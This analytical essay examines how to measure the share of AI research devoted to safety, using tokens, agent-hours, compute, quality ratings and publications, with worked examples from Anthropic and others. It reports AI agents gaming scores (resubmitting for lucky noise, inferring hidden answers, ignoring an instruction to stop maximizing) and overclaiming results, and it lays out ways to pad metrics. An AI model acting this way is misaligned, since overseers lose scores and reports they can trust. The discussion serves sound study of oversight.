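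All of this assumes that nobody is trying to influence the classifier. Johnston and colleagues report that about a quarter of Codex users use "skills," which are shared instructions for complex workflows. If a team added a sentence about safety to a skill that its agents loaded in every session, a classifier that relied on session text might label months of ordinary work as safety work. Using the project's budget code instead would prevent this, but then somebody at the company would choose the label.

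### A token and a second of thought

Once agents contribute more to research than people do, it might seem natural to treat their tokens as the new unit of research labor. There is a simple argument that the average token will be worth very little when that first happens. Agents produce far more tokens than researchers have seconds in which to think. If both groups contribute equally, then

value of a token ÷ value of a second of thought = researchers' seconds ÷ agents' tokens.

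If agents write 1,000 tokens for every second a researcher works, the agents and the researcher contribute equally when the average token is worth a thousandth of a second of the researcher's work.

OpenAI's spending figures allow a rough test of the argument's main premise. In the Terra example, a job costs $3.20 for every 100,000 output tokens. At that rate, the median researcher's $600 a day buys about 19 million output tokens, or 650 a second over an eight-hour day. OpenAI hasn't said which models its researchers use, but even if those models cost ten times as much as Terra, the median researcher's agents would write 65 tokens a second, so the premise holds.

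In the November update's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that is right, six people with agents are worth ten without them, and the agents add about two-thirds of a researcher for each person. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of tokens a day, or about 2,600 output tokens a second at the Terra rate. The average token would then be worth about one four-thousandth of a second of a researcher's work, or one four-hundredth if tokens cost ten times as much.

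These are people's guesses about a hypothetical trade, so the exact fraction means little. But the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even with large errors. Even after a sixfold reduction in tokens, like the one Friar describes, agents would still write far more tokens than researchers have seconds.

The argument is weaker in assuming that the two contributions have separate sizes. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If a person has the idea and agents write all the code, neither could have produced the result alone, and there's no single correct way to divide the credit.

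Tokens also vary widely in value around the average. A few tokens that suggest the right experiment can be worth more than a million that rewrite its logging code. A safety share measured in tokens requires safety tokens and other tokens to be worth about the same on average. There is no reason to expect that if capabilities agents mostly write code and safety agents mostly interpret results, and low average values don't show which side's tokens are worth more.

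### Employees who padded their token counts

In 2026, employees at several large technology companies used extra tokens on purpose because their employers or colleagues were counting them. The practice became common enough to get a name, "tokenmaxxing."

At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked more than 85,000 colleagues and gave out titles such as "Token Legend." Employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The Decoder reports that some left agents running for hours just to raise their token counts. The leaderboard went down two days after news of it broke. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said the employee had removed it by choice.

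Amazon employees did much the same, using an in-house tool called MeshClaw to automate unnecessary activity so that managers would see them using AI more, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that they were trying to climb a leaderboard, though it was unclear whether a high rank earned them much beyond "brownie points." In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely writes that developers at Microsoft and Salesforce also wasted tokens to meet usage metrics they treated as targets.

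These accounts rest largely on what employees told reporters. None gives the fraction of tokens wasted, and none concerns a safety team or OpenAI's research staff. They are still good evidence that people will pad a token count, because employees did so for very small rewards. A company trying to meet a public commitment on safety would have much more at stake than those employees did.

Some executives see high token use as a good sign. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 didn't use at least $250,000 of tokens. By October, OpenAI's median researcher was using about $600,000 of tokens a year at list prices, assuming 250 working days. That spending may reflect useful work, but nobody could tell from the amount alone. By the summer, IT之家 reports, more companies were finding that the gains from maximizing token use might not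 justify the bills.

A developer could pad its safety share cheaply. Suppose its research used 60 trillion tokens a month, as many as Meta's employees did, and safety accounted for 5%. Raising that share to 20% would take another 11.25 trillion safety tokens a month. If agents added them by having Luna reread old files, the input would cost about $2.3 million a month at list prices, and less with caching.

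The same trick would hardly affect a share of spending. If the original tokens cost as much on average as those in the Terra example, the developer was spending about $175 million a month, and the extra $2.3 million would raise safety's share only from 5% to 6.2%. Reaching 20% would take about $33 million. A safety team could still raise its share of spending by moving to a more expensive model or turning on fast mode, and it could defend either change as an effort to do better work.

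## Weighting research by quality: Anthropic's automation index and counts of publications

Tokens are easy to pad because each one counts whether or not it helps to produce anything. Quality-weighted output counts results instead, and multiplies each by a rating of its worth:

quality-weighted output = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *r* is the number of results of one kind, such as new methods or tests of a model, and *w* is the weight of each result of that kind. The safety share is the sum of *w* × *r* for safety results divided by the same sum for all results. An agent adds nothing to either sum by rereading a file ten times. But somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice can change the share as much as such repetition can change a share based on activity.

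### Choosing the weights

A hypothetical developer finishes 100 research results in a year, 20 of them on safety. The averages in the table are invented.

| Weight | Average safety result | Average other result | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a plain count) | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Hours a skilled person would need | 20 | 40 | 11% |
| Expert rating, from 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| Later projects that use the result | 2 | 5 | 9% |

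The hours a skilled person would need are the closest match to headcount, and a developer can estimate them as soon as a task ends. An agent gets no extra credit for working slowly or waiting overnight for an experiment. But hours measure how laborious a task is, so a week of tedious reformatting counts for 40 hours and a remark that exposes a fatal flaw in an experiment counts for five minutes. Agents also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and weighting by human hours would credit that work in full. One guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code with very little value.

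Experts can judge worth more directly, but they disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion, and it reached 77% once the team kept only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. A developer rating its own research couldn't drop the close calls, although finished results are probably easier to judge than proposals.

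Disagreement among raters affects a total less than it affects any single rating. If each rating has a random error of about 50%, the sum for 100 equally valuable results is off by only about 5%. But a bias the raters share, such as a preference for fashionable topics, doesn't average out.

Results can also be weighted by how other researchers later used them, rather than by opinions of their quality. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to proposals. It gives AI models the literature up to 2025 and scores the models' ideas by how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. A developer could similarly weight each result by the number of later projects that build on it. This would favor capabilities research, which has more people available to build on each result. Dividing by the average for the field would remove that advantage, but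 it would also assume that an average safety result is worth as much as an average capabilities result, and the weights were partly meant to determine whether that is true.

The last candidate is to weight each result by its effect on a measured safety problem. For example, a method that stopped models from attacking the surrounding security systems in OpenAI's test would get a large weight. This is probably the best way to judge a safety team's work, as long as nobody trains the model to pass the test. But it is useless for measuring the safety share, because most capabilities results would score zero and safety would make up nearly 100% of the total by construction.

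### Who does the work at Anthropic

Anthropic already sorts and rates research tasks on the scale that a quality-weighted count would need, but it rates who did the work. For the automation index in its September 2026 post, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks and used 542 task categories, of which 378 are the finest divisions. Claude then rated how far AI had automated the work, using the six levels that Epoch AI had published in June with its list of research tasks:

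| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with lookups or polishing a text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
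| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Wheatley, the worry behind the index is that AI will shift from collaborating to leading and making consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The levels don't quite capture this shift, because Claude can lead a task that a person chose, and the 26% could consist entirely of such tasks.

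The index doesn't measure how valuable the research is. It gives a 5 to a pointless experiment that Claude ran from start to finish and a 0 to a discovery that a person made alone. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raises a related objection to any "fraction of work done by AIs", arguing that having AIs changes which work a company does. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks and then starts another 100 that nobody would otherwise have done. Its share rises to 63%, although people are still doing all the work they did before.

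Claude's ratings are another source of error, since the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is blurry. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale "quite subjective." If Claude led 20% of the tasks and collaborated on 40%, a rater that mistook 15% of the collaborations for leading would report that Claude led 26%. Comparing Claude's ratings with people's on a random sample would show how often such mistakes happen.

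Anthropic could report the index separately for safety if it sorted the tasks by purpose. If 6% of the 15,000 tasks were safety work, matching Anthropic's 2026 estimate that safety used 6% of research compute, there would be 900 safety tasks. A random sample of that size would estimate the index for safety to within about three percentage points. It would be far too small to estimate the index for safety in each of the 378 finest categories, which would average two or three safety tasks.

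A separate figure for safety would be useful as a warning. If Claude led 13% of safety tasks and 26% of all tasks, safety would make up only 3% of the work Claude led, half its share of all tasks. But the figure could rise without more safety research. If people handed 100 safety tasks to Claude and the results were the same, the safety team would look more automated but achieve no more, unless the people freed did other useful work.

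### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

Outsiders can count a company's publications, though they can't see its internal tasks. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, all from before 2026. He gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then counted each publication as safety or not, and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

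The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, because people in AI safety generally rank Anthropic first for its commitment to safety. He suggests that Anthropic's safety research may have held steady while the people working on products such as Claude Code, its coding agent, published more.

Finke warns that the three companies' publications aren't equivalent. Adding a paper to an index is a smaller step than putting a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does. He thinks DeepMind's share comes closest to how researchers actually divide their time. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, about six a year, so one more safety post can move a year's share by more than ten percentage points. In the cross-posted version of the study, Finke adds that the companies'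 confidence intervals overlap or nearly do.

Rounding each title to a yes or no creates a further error. If the Gemini model gives each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, the best estimate is four safety publications, but rounding gives none. Adding up the probabilities would avoid this, though a title can still be a poor guide to what a paper contains.

Readers of the cross-post found larger problems. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts, including *TASTE*, appear only on its separate alignment blog, which Finke had missed. A count that found 30 safety posts among 86 but missed another 30 would put the safety share at 35% instead of 52%. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share for reasons that have little to do with its priorities.

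The most damaging objection, from the same reader, is that leading developers rarely publish research that improves their most advanced models. Suppose a company finishes 10 safety results and 90 capabilities results, then publishes eight of the safety results and nine of the capabilities results. Safety makes up 10% of its research but 47% of its publications. The company could raise safety's share of its publications further by keeping more capabilities work secret, which it would already have good commercial reasons to do.

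Finke replied that he would have expected successful results to come out after about six months. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment support the reader's point, since the company said they were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Under that policy, outsiders are less likely to see a capabilities result the more valuable it is. Weighting publications by quality can't correct for this, because the most valuable results are missing from the list.

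### Rating thousands of AI-written results

A developer could rate its unpublished results too, but agents produce more than people have time to judge. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. People would therefore have to rate a sample or leave the rating to AI.

Sampling works badly if a few results account for most of the value. Suppose 990 of 1,000 safety results are worth one point each and the other ten are worth 100 each, for a total of 1,990. A random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing all ten valuable results, and the estimated total is then 1,000. If the sample includes exactly one, the estimate is 2,980. The developer could have experts look for the exceptional results separately, but it would then need to search the capabilities results equally thoroughly to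 keep the share fair.

AI raters are not yet good judges of safety research, though they could read all of it. When Baig and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' preferences 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of guessing. The test has only 92 pairs, so each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, but the experts' score of 77% is still well above the models' scores. There was also some evidence that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in its prompt, which would lead them to reward tidy answers to unimportant questions.

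The quality of finished papers is also hard to judge. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of AI-written papers, concludes that one AI reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation." A second kind of review, which also considered the research artifacts behind the papers, revealed three types of failure.

A developer also cannot rely on an agent's own account of its results. Owen and Bye (2026) answer the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." In Epoch AI's test, agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper they had not seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, their best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.

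If the ratings are inflated in the same way for all research, the error cancels out of the share, as uniform padding does, but not if one side learns which features raise the ratings. A safety team could have its agents draft each report several times and submit the version that the AI rater scored highest, which would raise the team's weighted output without changing its findings.

Publishing more papers can inflate safety's share even when raters are honest. A scale from 1 to 5 is fine for comparing proposals, but it makes a worthless paper count a fifth as much as the best one. If the developer in the first example adds 100 worthless safety papers and each gets a 1, safety's total rises from 80 to 180 and its share from 25% to 43%. Starting the scale at zero would prevent this. Splitting one good result into five papers is harder to prevent, because each paper may deserve a respectable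 score when a rater sees it alone.

Many AI-written papers would also deserve more than a zero on technique. Hall and Myers (2026, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*) tested models in political economy and found that the newest ones design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. If the same is true in AI safety, a developer could produce many competent papers that hardly matter, and a rater who scored mainly for method would give them high marks.

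The importance of a question may take years to become clear. Baig and colleagues note that research on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future AI systems, so raters can't fully judge it until those systems exist. A developer could publish provisional ratings and revise them later, but the revisions might be large. In the first example, if one safety result rated 4 later turned out to deserve a 50, the safety share for that year would rise from 25% to 34%. Some valuable work would always be underrated. For example, if a warning persuades everyone to abandon a dangerous training method, there will be no accident and few later projects to count as evidence of its value.

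### How fast the research from a chip-hour changes

An input would be a good substitute for quality-weighted output if each unit produced a steady amount of research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that this amount can change within months. They tested AI models on eight open-ended research tasks, including training language models, selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, wrote the code and ran it on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

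The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score ÷ compute the model needs to reach the same score.

If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the recent pace, it would grow 16-fold in a year, though the uncertainty in the doubling time allows anything from about 5-fold to 130-fold.

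In the same experiments, the models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Late in an attempt, a small improvement can take many hours of chip time, so a slightly better model may reach the expert's score far sooner. A developer that wanted to weight its compute by productivity would have to choose between a measure that grows 16-fold in a year and one that less than doubles.

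TasteVal also leaves out some of what research requires. Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems themselves, so the models didn't have to decide what was worth studying, and they chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. The compute budget doesn't count the compute the tested model uses for its own thinking. Even with exact scoring, the team had to look for submissions that broke the rules to score well, for instance by training on data reserved for checking the results.

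If productivity grew equally for everyone, the safety share of compute would still be informative. Suppose safety starts the year with 6% of research compute, produces 6% of the research, and keeps the same share of compute all year. If every chip-hour becomes 16 times as productive, safety still produces 6% of the research. If safety's chip-hours become only four times as productive while all others become 16 times as productive, safety's share of the research falls to 1.6%, but its reported share of compute is still 6%.

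### Why capabilities research may speed up first

There is a serious argument that productivity will grow faster in capabilities research than in safety research, because capabilities results are easier to check. An agent trying to make training more efficient can run an experiment, check whether the model reached the same score with less compute, and try again. Developers can also use these scores to train the next generation of agents to do such research better. Much safety research lacks such a score. If a model stops lying in a test, it may have become honest or it may have learned to recognize the test, and an agent that can't distinguish the two can't determine whether more work is needed. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to build tools for capabilities research.

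The evidence so far is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Lorica notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be smaller. Models also did better against experts in TasteVal, where every task had a score, than in *TASTE*, where the only standard was expert opinion. But one test involves running experiments and the other judging proposals, so the gap may have little to do with safety.

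Plenty of safety work is easy to score. TasteVal included resistance to adversarial prompts, and developers can measure how often a monitor catches a misbehaving model. If safety researchers turned more of their problems into tests like these, agents could help with them as readily as with capabilities. But agents might speed up the measurable part of safety while the rest fell further behind. A count of results would hide this, since most of the results would come from the measurable part.

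Capabilities research has hard parts as well. The agents in Epoch AI's test fell far short of the human-written technique even though they had a clear score to improve. Some capabilities work also depends on very large training runs, which extra agents can't replace. Safety research generally needs less compute, so each additional agent may achieve more there. With the illustrative exponents from the discussion of compute, 0.8 on labor for safety and 0.55 for capabilities, ten times as much effective labor would multiply safety research by 6.3 and capabilities research by 3.5. But this assumes that agents increase effective labor by the same factor in both fields. If safety results were so hard to check that effective labor there grew less than about fivefold, while capabilities got the full tenfold increase, capabilities research would still speed up more.

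A general improvement in AI judgment could also help both fields at about the same time. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human experts on *TASTE*. The lag might then last only months, though a lot of capabilities research can happen in a few months at the recent rate of progress. A developer could shorten the lag by giving its safety researchers new models first.

If the argument is right, equal inputs will produce unequal progress. Suppose a developer divides its agent-hours equally between safety and capabilities, and better agents then make each hour 1.5 times as productive in safety and four times as productive in capabilities. Safety's share of the progress falls from 50% to 27%. To restore an equal split, the developer would have to give safety 73% of the agent-hours. A developer that started with 6% of its agent-hours on safety would have to raise that share to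 14.5% to keep safety's share of the progress at 6%.

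## Anthropic's nine-agent alignment experiment counted in every unit

On April 14, 2026, Anthropic published an alignment experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an open problem. The company reported a numerical score and the agents' running time and cost. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the experiment, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details.

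The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong AI model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In Anthropic's main test, a small model read pairs of chatbot answers and guessed which one people preferred, often wrongly. The agents had these guesses but not the correct answers, and they had to find a way to train a model eight times as large to outperform its teacher.

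The score is the share of a performance gap that the larger model recovers:

gap recovered = (student's performance − teacher's performance) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's performance)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on the correct answers. As a hypothetical example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

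Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace, where it could write code and train models. It sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. The agents shared findings on a forum and stored their code where the others could use it. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. The researchers didn't prescribe a workflow, because agents in earlier trials did worse when they had to follow fixed steps.

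Two researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents started from that baseline and reached 97% within five days. They ran for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in tokens and model training.

### Other tasks and a larger model

The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on a set of math problems and 47% on a set of coding problems, which was still double the human baseline. Their second-best method recovered 75% on math but made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied on the student model's judgments before training, which were much weaker for code.

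The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The method treats the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence, combines them with the student's own predictions, and trains on the result. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as one that recovered 78% of the gap in the original test. If they are right, the 97% method has no published test on a production model. The researchers suspect their trial was too simple, since they asked the model only for a quick choice between two answers.

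The scoring had flaws too. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so some trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the best result. Others inferred hidden answers from changes in the score or found shortcuts that had nothing to do with the teacher. On math, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but repeated scoring on the same data can raise scores through luck as well as skill, so 97% is probably somewhat too high. The 94% on math is good evidence that luck wasn't the main explanation.

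Methods transferred better in a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of five agents were given ten problems to fix in small models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The agents had to improve scores on three to five tests of each problem at once. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimized for only one test, the improvement didn't generalize, which may help explain the weaker transfer in April, when the agents worked on a single dataset.

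### The same work in each unit

The experiment used nine parallel agents, but they didn't all run for the full five days. Nine agents running nonstop for 120 hours would log 1,080 agent-hours. The actual total was 800, so if the experiment took the full five days, an average of at most 6.7 agents were running at a time. Wen and colleagues mention late stages with fewer than five agents left, so a count of running agents would have varied by day.

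The 800 agent-hours come to about 89 hours per agent, or 100 eight-hour agent-workdays, and each agent-hour cost $22.50. These figures leave out the people who chose the problem, built the datasets and tried to make the scoring hard to cheat. Their work would add to the human hours, but Anthropic hasn't published how long it took.

Anthropic also hasn't published the number of tokens or chip-hours, though the $18,000 budget limits both. In April, Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to Morph's *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026). At those prices, the budget could have bought 3.6 billion input tokens or 720 million output tokens, and more with discounts for rereading stored text. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists H100s at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. At the lowest price, $18,000 would rent about 12,000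 chip-hours.

Inference costs in two other projects suggest that most of the money went to chips. Chen and colleagues report that their agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, cost about $4 an hour in inference. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that used Opus 4.6 for two weeks and cost just under $20,000 in total. If all 16 ran nonstop, that is about $3.70 per agent-hour. At $4 an hour, the nine agents' inference would have cost $3,200, leaving $14,800 for chips.

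This makes it risky to convert one unit into another, even for similar research. In the follow-up study, a team tried roughly 150 methods per problem and trained each for about 30 minutes on one chip. The training took about 75 chip-hours for as many as 240 agent-hours, or about 0.3 chip-hours per agent-hour. If the April experiment spent $14,800 on H100s, it used at least 2.7 chip-hours per agent-hour, even at the highest rental price. Applying April's ratio to the follow-up's agent-hours would therefore overestimate its training compute several times over.

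Token counts can also change when the work doesn't. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 and later models may divide the same text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier models. If a safety team switched to one of these models before other teams did, its share of tokens could rise for this reason alone.

### What an hour of research achieved

Anthropic reported the human effort in days, not hours. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, they gained 23 percentage points in 80 hours, or 0.29 points an hour. The agents gained 97 points in 800 hours, or 0.12 points an hour, though their final score was about four times as high.

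That comparison overstates what both groups contributed. The agents started with 23 of their 97 points, so they gained 74, or 0.09 an hour. The two researchers got part of their 23 points from the people who invented the four methods.

The comparison also depends on whether the scarce resource is labor, time or money. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 80 hours would cost $12,000, not counting the chips the two researchers used.

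| | Two people | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 23 | 74 |
| Points per hour of labor | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Points per day elapsed | 3.3 | 14.8 |
| Points per $1,000 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

People were about three times as productive as the agents per hour of work, but the agents were more than four times as fast in calendar time and cost about half as much per point. A developer in a hurry would reasonably prefer the agents.

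Gains also tend to get harder near the top of the scale. Tuning known methods may be enough for the first 20 points, while the last 20 may take new ideas. Measuring the time it takes to halve the remaining gap can account for this. The two people reduced the gap from 100% to 77%, a rate of 212 human-hours per halving. The agents reduced it from 77% to 3%, or 4.7 halvings, at 171 agent-hours each. By this measure, an agent-hour was worth slightly more than a human-hour.

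Small errors matter a lot so close to the ceiling. If the agents' true result was 93%, each halving took them 231 hours, and people were again more productive. So an agent-hour could be worth anywhere from about a third of a human hour to one and a quarter human hours, even in a single experiment with an unusually clear score.

In the follow-up, agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, or 32 agent-hours if all five were running. The human participants had submitted about four ideas per problem and could spend up to eight hours on each idea, for a similar total of up to about 32 hours per problem. The comparison is rough because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as direct.

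### Padding the experiment in five ways

Someone could make the experiment look much larger without finding a better method. The calculation of how much larger assumes that the agents used 600 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens, which would cost $4,000 at April's prices. That is $5 per agent-hour, close to what Chen and colleagues paid, and the ratio of input to output tokens is close to that in Carlini's project. The calculation also assumes that the other $14,000 rented 4,000 chip-hours for experiments at a market price of $3.50 each.

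The agents recover 97% of the gap in every row of the table.

| Change | Instances | Agent-hours | Tokens | Chip-hours for experiments | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 800 | 640 million | 4,000 | – |
| Duplicate every agent and its experiments | 18 | 1,600 | 1.28 billion | 8,000 | $18,000 |
| Double the length of all messages | 9 | 800 | 1.28 billion | 4,000 | $4,000 |
| Leave the agents waiting for another 800 hours | 9 | 1,600 | 640 million | 4,000 | $0 to $64 |
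| Use a smaller model and five times as many copies | 45 | 4,000 | 3.2 billion | 4,000 | $0 |
| Add an unneeded training run | 9 | 800 | 640 million | 8,000 | $14,000 |

If this experiment were all of a developer's safety work and made up 5% of its research in each unit, doubling the experiment's count in one unit would raise the safety share in that unit to 9.5%, and multiplying the count by five would raise it to 21%.

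**Duplicating every agent** raises all four counts, but it's the most expensive change because the duplicates repeat the experiments. If they only read the original agents' results, the extra cost would be $4,000 and chip-hours would stay the same. The table also assumes that the duplicates discover nothing new. Real copies would make somewhat different choices, so they would add some research, though with diminishing returns.

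Duplication can also happen by accident. When Carlini's 16 agents tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. A log of agent-hours would have recorded 16 busy agents. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem when it ran nine agents without giving them different starting points. They soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little less than three times as much of the gap as the human researchers, or at most 69%. That beat the human baseline by at most 46 points, compared with 74 for the nine agents that had different starting points.

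**Longer messages** increase both what the agents read and what they write, and the table's figures are based on both doubling. Rereading stored text costs a tenth of the normal input price on Opus 4.6, so the extra cost could be as low as $1,300. Agent-hours needn't change if the agents do the extra writing while their experiments run.

An auditor would struggle to prove that the longer messages were padding, because sharing detailed findings can help. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from one run, the agents' improvement on the safety tests fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the maximum possible. That was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a team could reasonably cite it to defend detailed notes.

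The cheapest way to raise an agent-hour count is to have agents wait. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a fee of $0.08 an hour for agents that the company hosts, on top of token costs, but the fee doesn't apply while an agent is idle. Matching the experiment's 800 agent-hours by waiting would therefore cost nothing, or $64 if the agents kept a trivial program running and the system counted them as active. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic had running at once in August would reach that total if they all paused for 96 seconds.

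In a test by the software company Red Hat (2026), one agent ran 198 training experiments of five minutes each in 24 hours. Training took 16.5 of those hours, so the agent could have spent more than two-thirds of the day waiting. Even without any padding, one developer could report 24 agent-hours for this work, while another that excluded waiting could report 7.5. If the agents in the table's example also kept their chips reserved while waiting, the allocated chip-hours would double and the cost would rise by $14,000.

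Switching to a smaller model raises the counts the most. In April, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost a fifth as much per token as Opus 4.6, according to Morph, so five times as many tokens would cost the same. By November, Anthropic charged a fortieth as much for Haiku 5.5 as for Opus 5.5 for prompts under 100,000 tokens. At those prices, the original tokens would cost $3,200 with Opus, and five times as many would cost $400 with Haiku. The developer would save $2,800 while reporting five times as many agent-hours.

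This example's weak point is its assumption that a smaller model would find the same method. More copies can't always make up for less ability. Carlini writes that the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that the compiler Opus 4.5 built still couldn't compile large projects. A weaker model would probably also test more bad ideas, which would use more chips. But many research chores are easier than inventing a training method, and a small model could do those without changing the result.

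**An unneeded training run** raises only the chip-hour count. Another 4,000 chip-hours would cost $14,000 at the assumed price, or about $6,000 to $28,000 across the rental prices IntuitionLabs found. Unless the developer has idle chips, this is much more expensive than inflating the other units. Doubling the agent-hours costs at most $64, and doubling the tokens with longer messages costs as little as $1,300.

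### When repetition raises the score

Repeating an experiment can inflate its result as well as the number of units counted. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score through random variation. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was one of these resubmissions.

Agents at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, did this on a larger scale, according to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. The organization asked a team of Claude agents to collect evidence for a blog post and had an AI model score each version. The agents worked out that the scores were noisy and began submitting the same text repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to stop trying to maximize the score, but the agents mostly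 kept following their original instruction to do so.

Even when measurement noise is small, repeating a test and keeping the best result can inflate the score substantially. Suppose a method really recovers 90% of the gap and each measurement has a standard error of three percentage points. The best of ten measurements would average about 95%, and the best of 150 about 98%. The repeats would add agent-hours, tokens and perhaps chip-hours, and the higher score would make this extra work look productive. Testing the final method once on fresh data would remove most of this bias.

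A score can also fail to reflect good research. In another Arcadia Impact experiment, the agents had to hide a behavior in a model so that later training wouldn't remove it. They reached the top of the scoring scale almost immediately, then invented harder tests and found methods that passed them. The researchers considered this by far their most successful run, but the original score could reflect almost none of that progress.

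## GovAI's proposed metrics and METR's inspection of Anthropic

Whichever unit a developer chooses, its own staff do the counting. To check the result, an outsider needs suitable records and permission to see them.

Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, worked on the first of these needs in a March 2026 paper. They proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. Chan and colleagues rate each metric's feasibility, meaning how easily a company could collect it, and its sensitivity, meaning how much it would give away to competitors or critics. Six of the metrics bear on a safety share:

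| Metric | What the developer reports | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by activity | Compute used for each kind of work | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute as a percentage of research spending | Compute costs ÷ all research and development costs | High | Moderate |
| Headcount by team | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
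| Staff surveys | How much AI speeds up each kind of work | High | Low |
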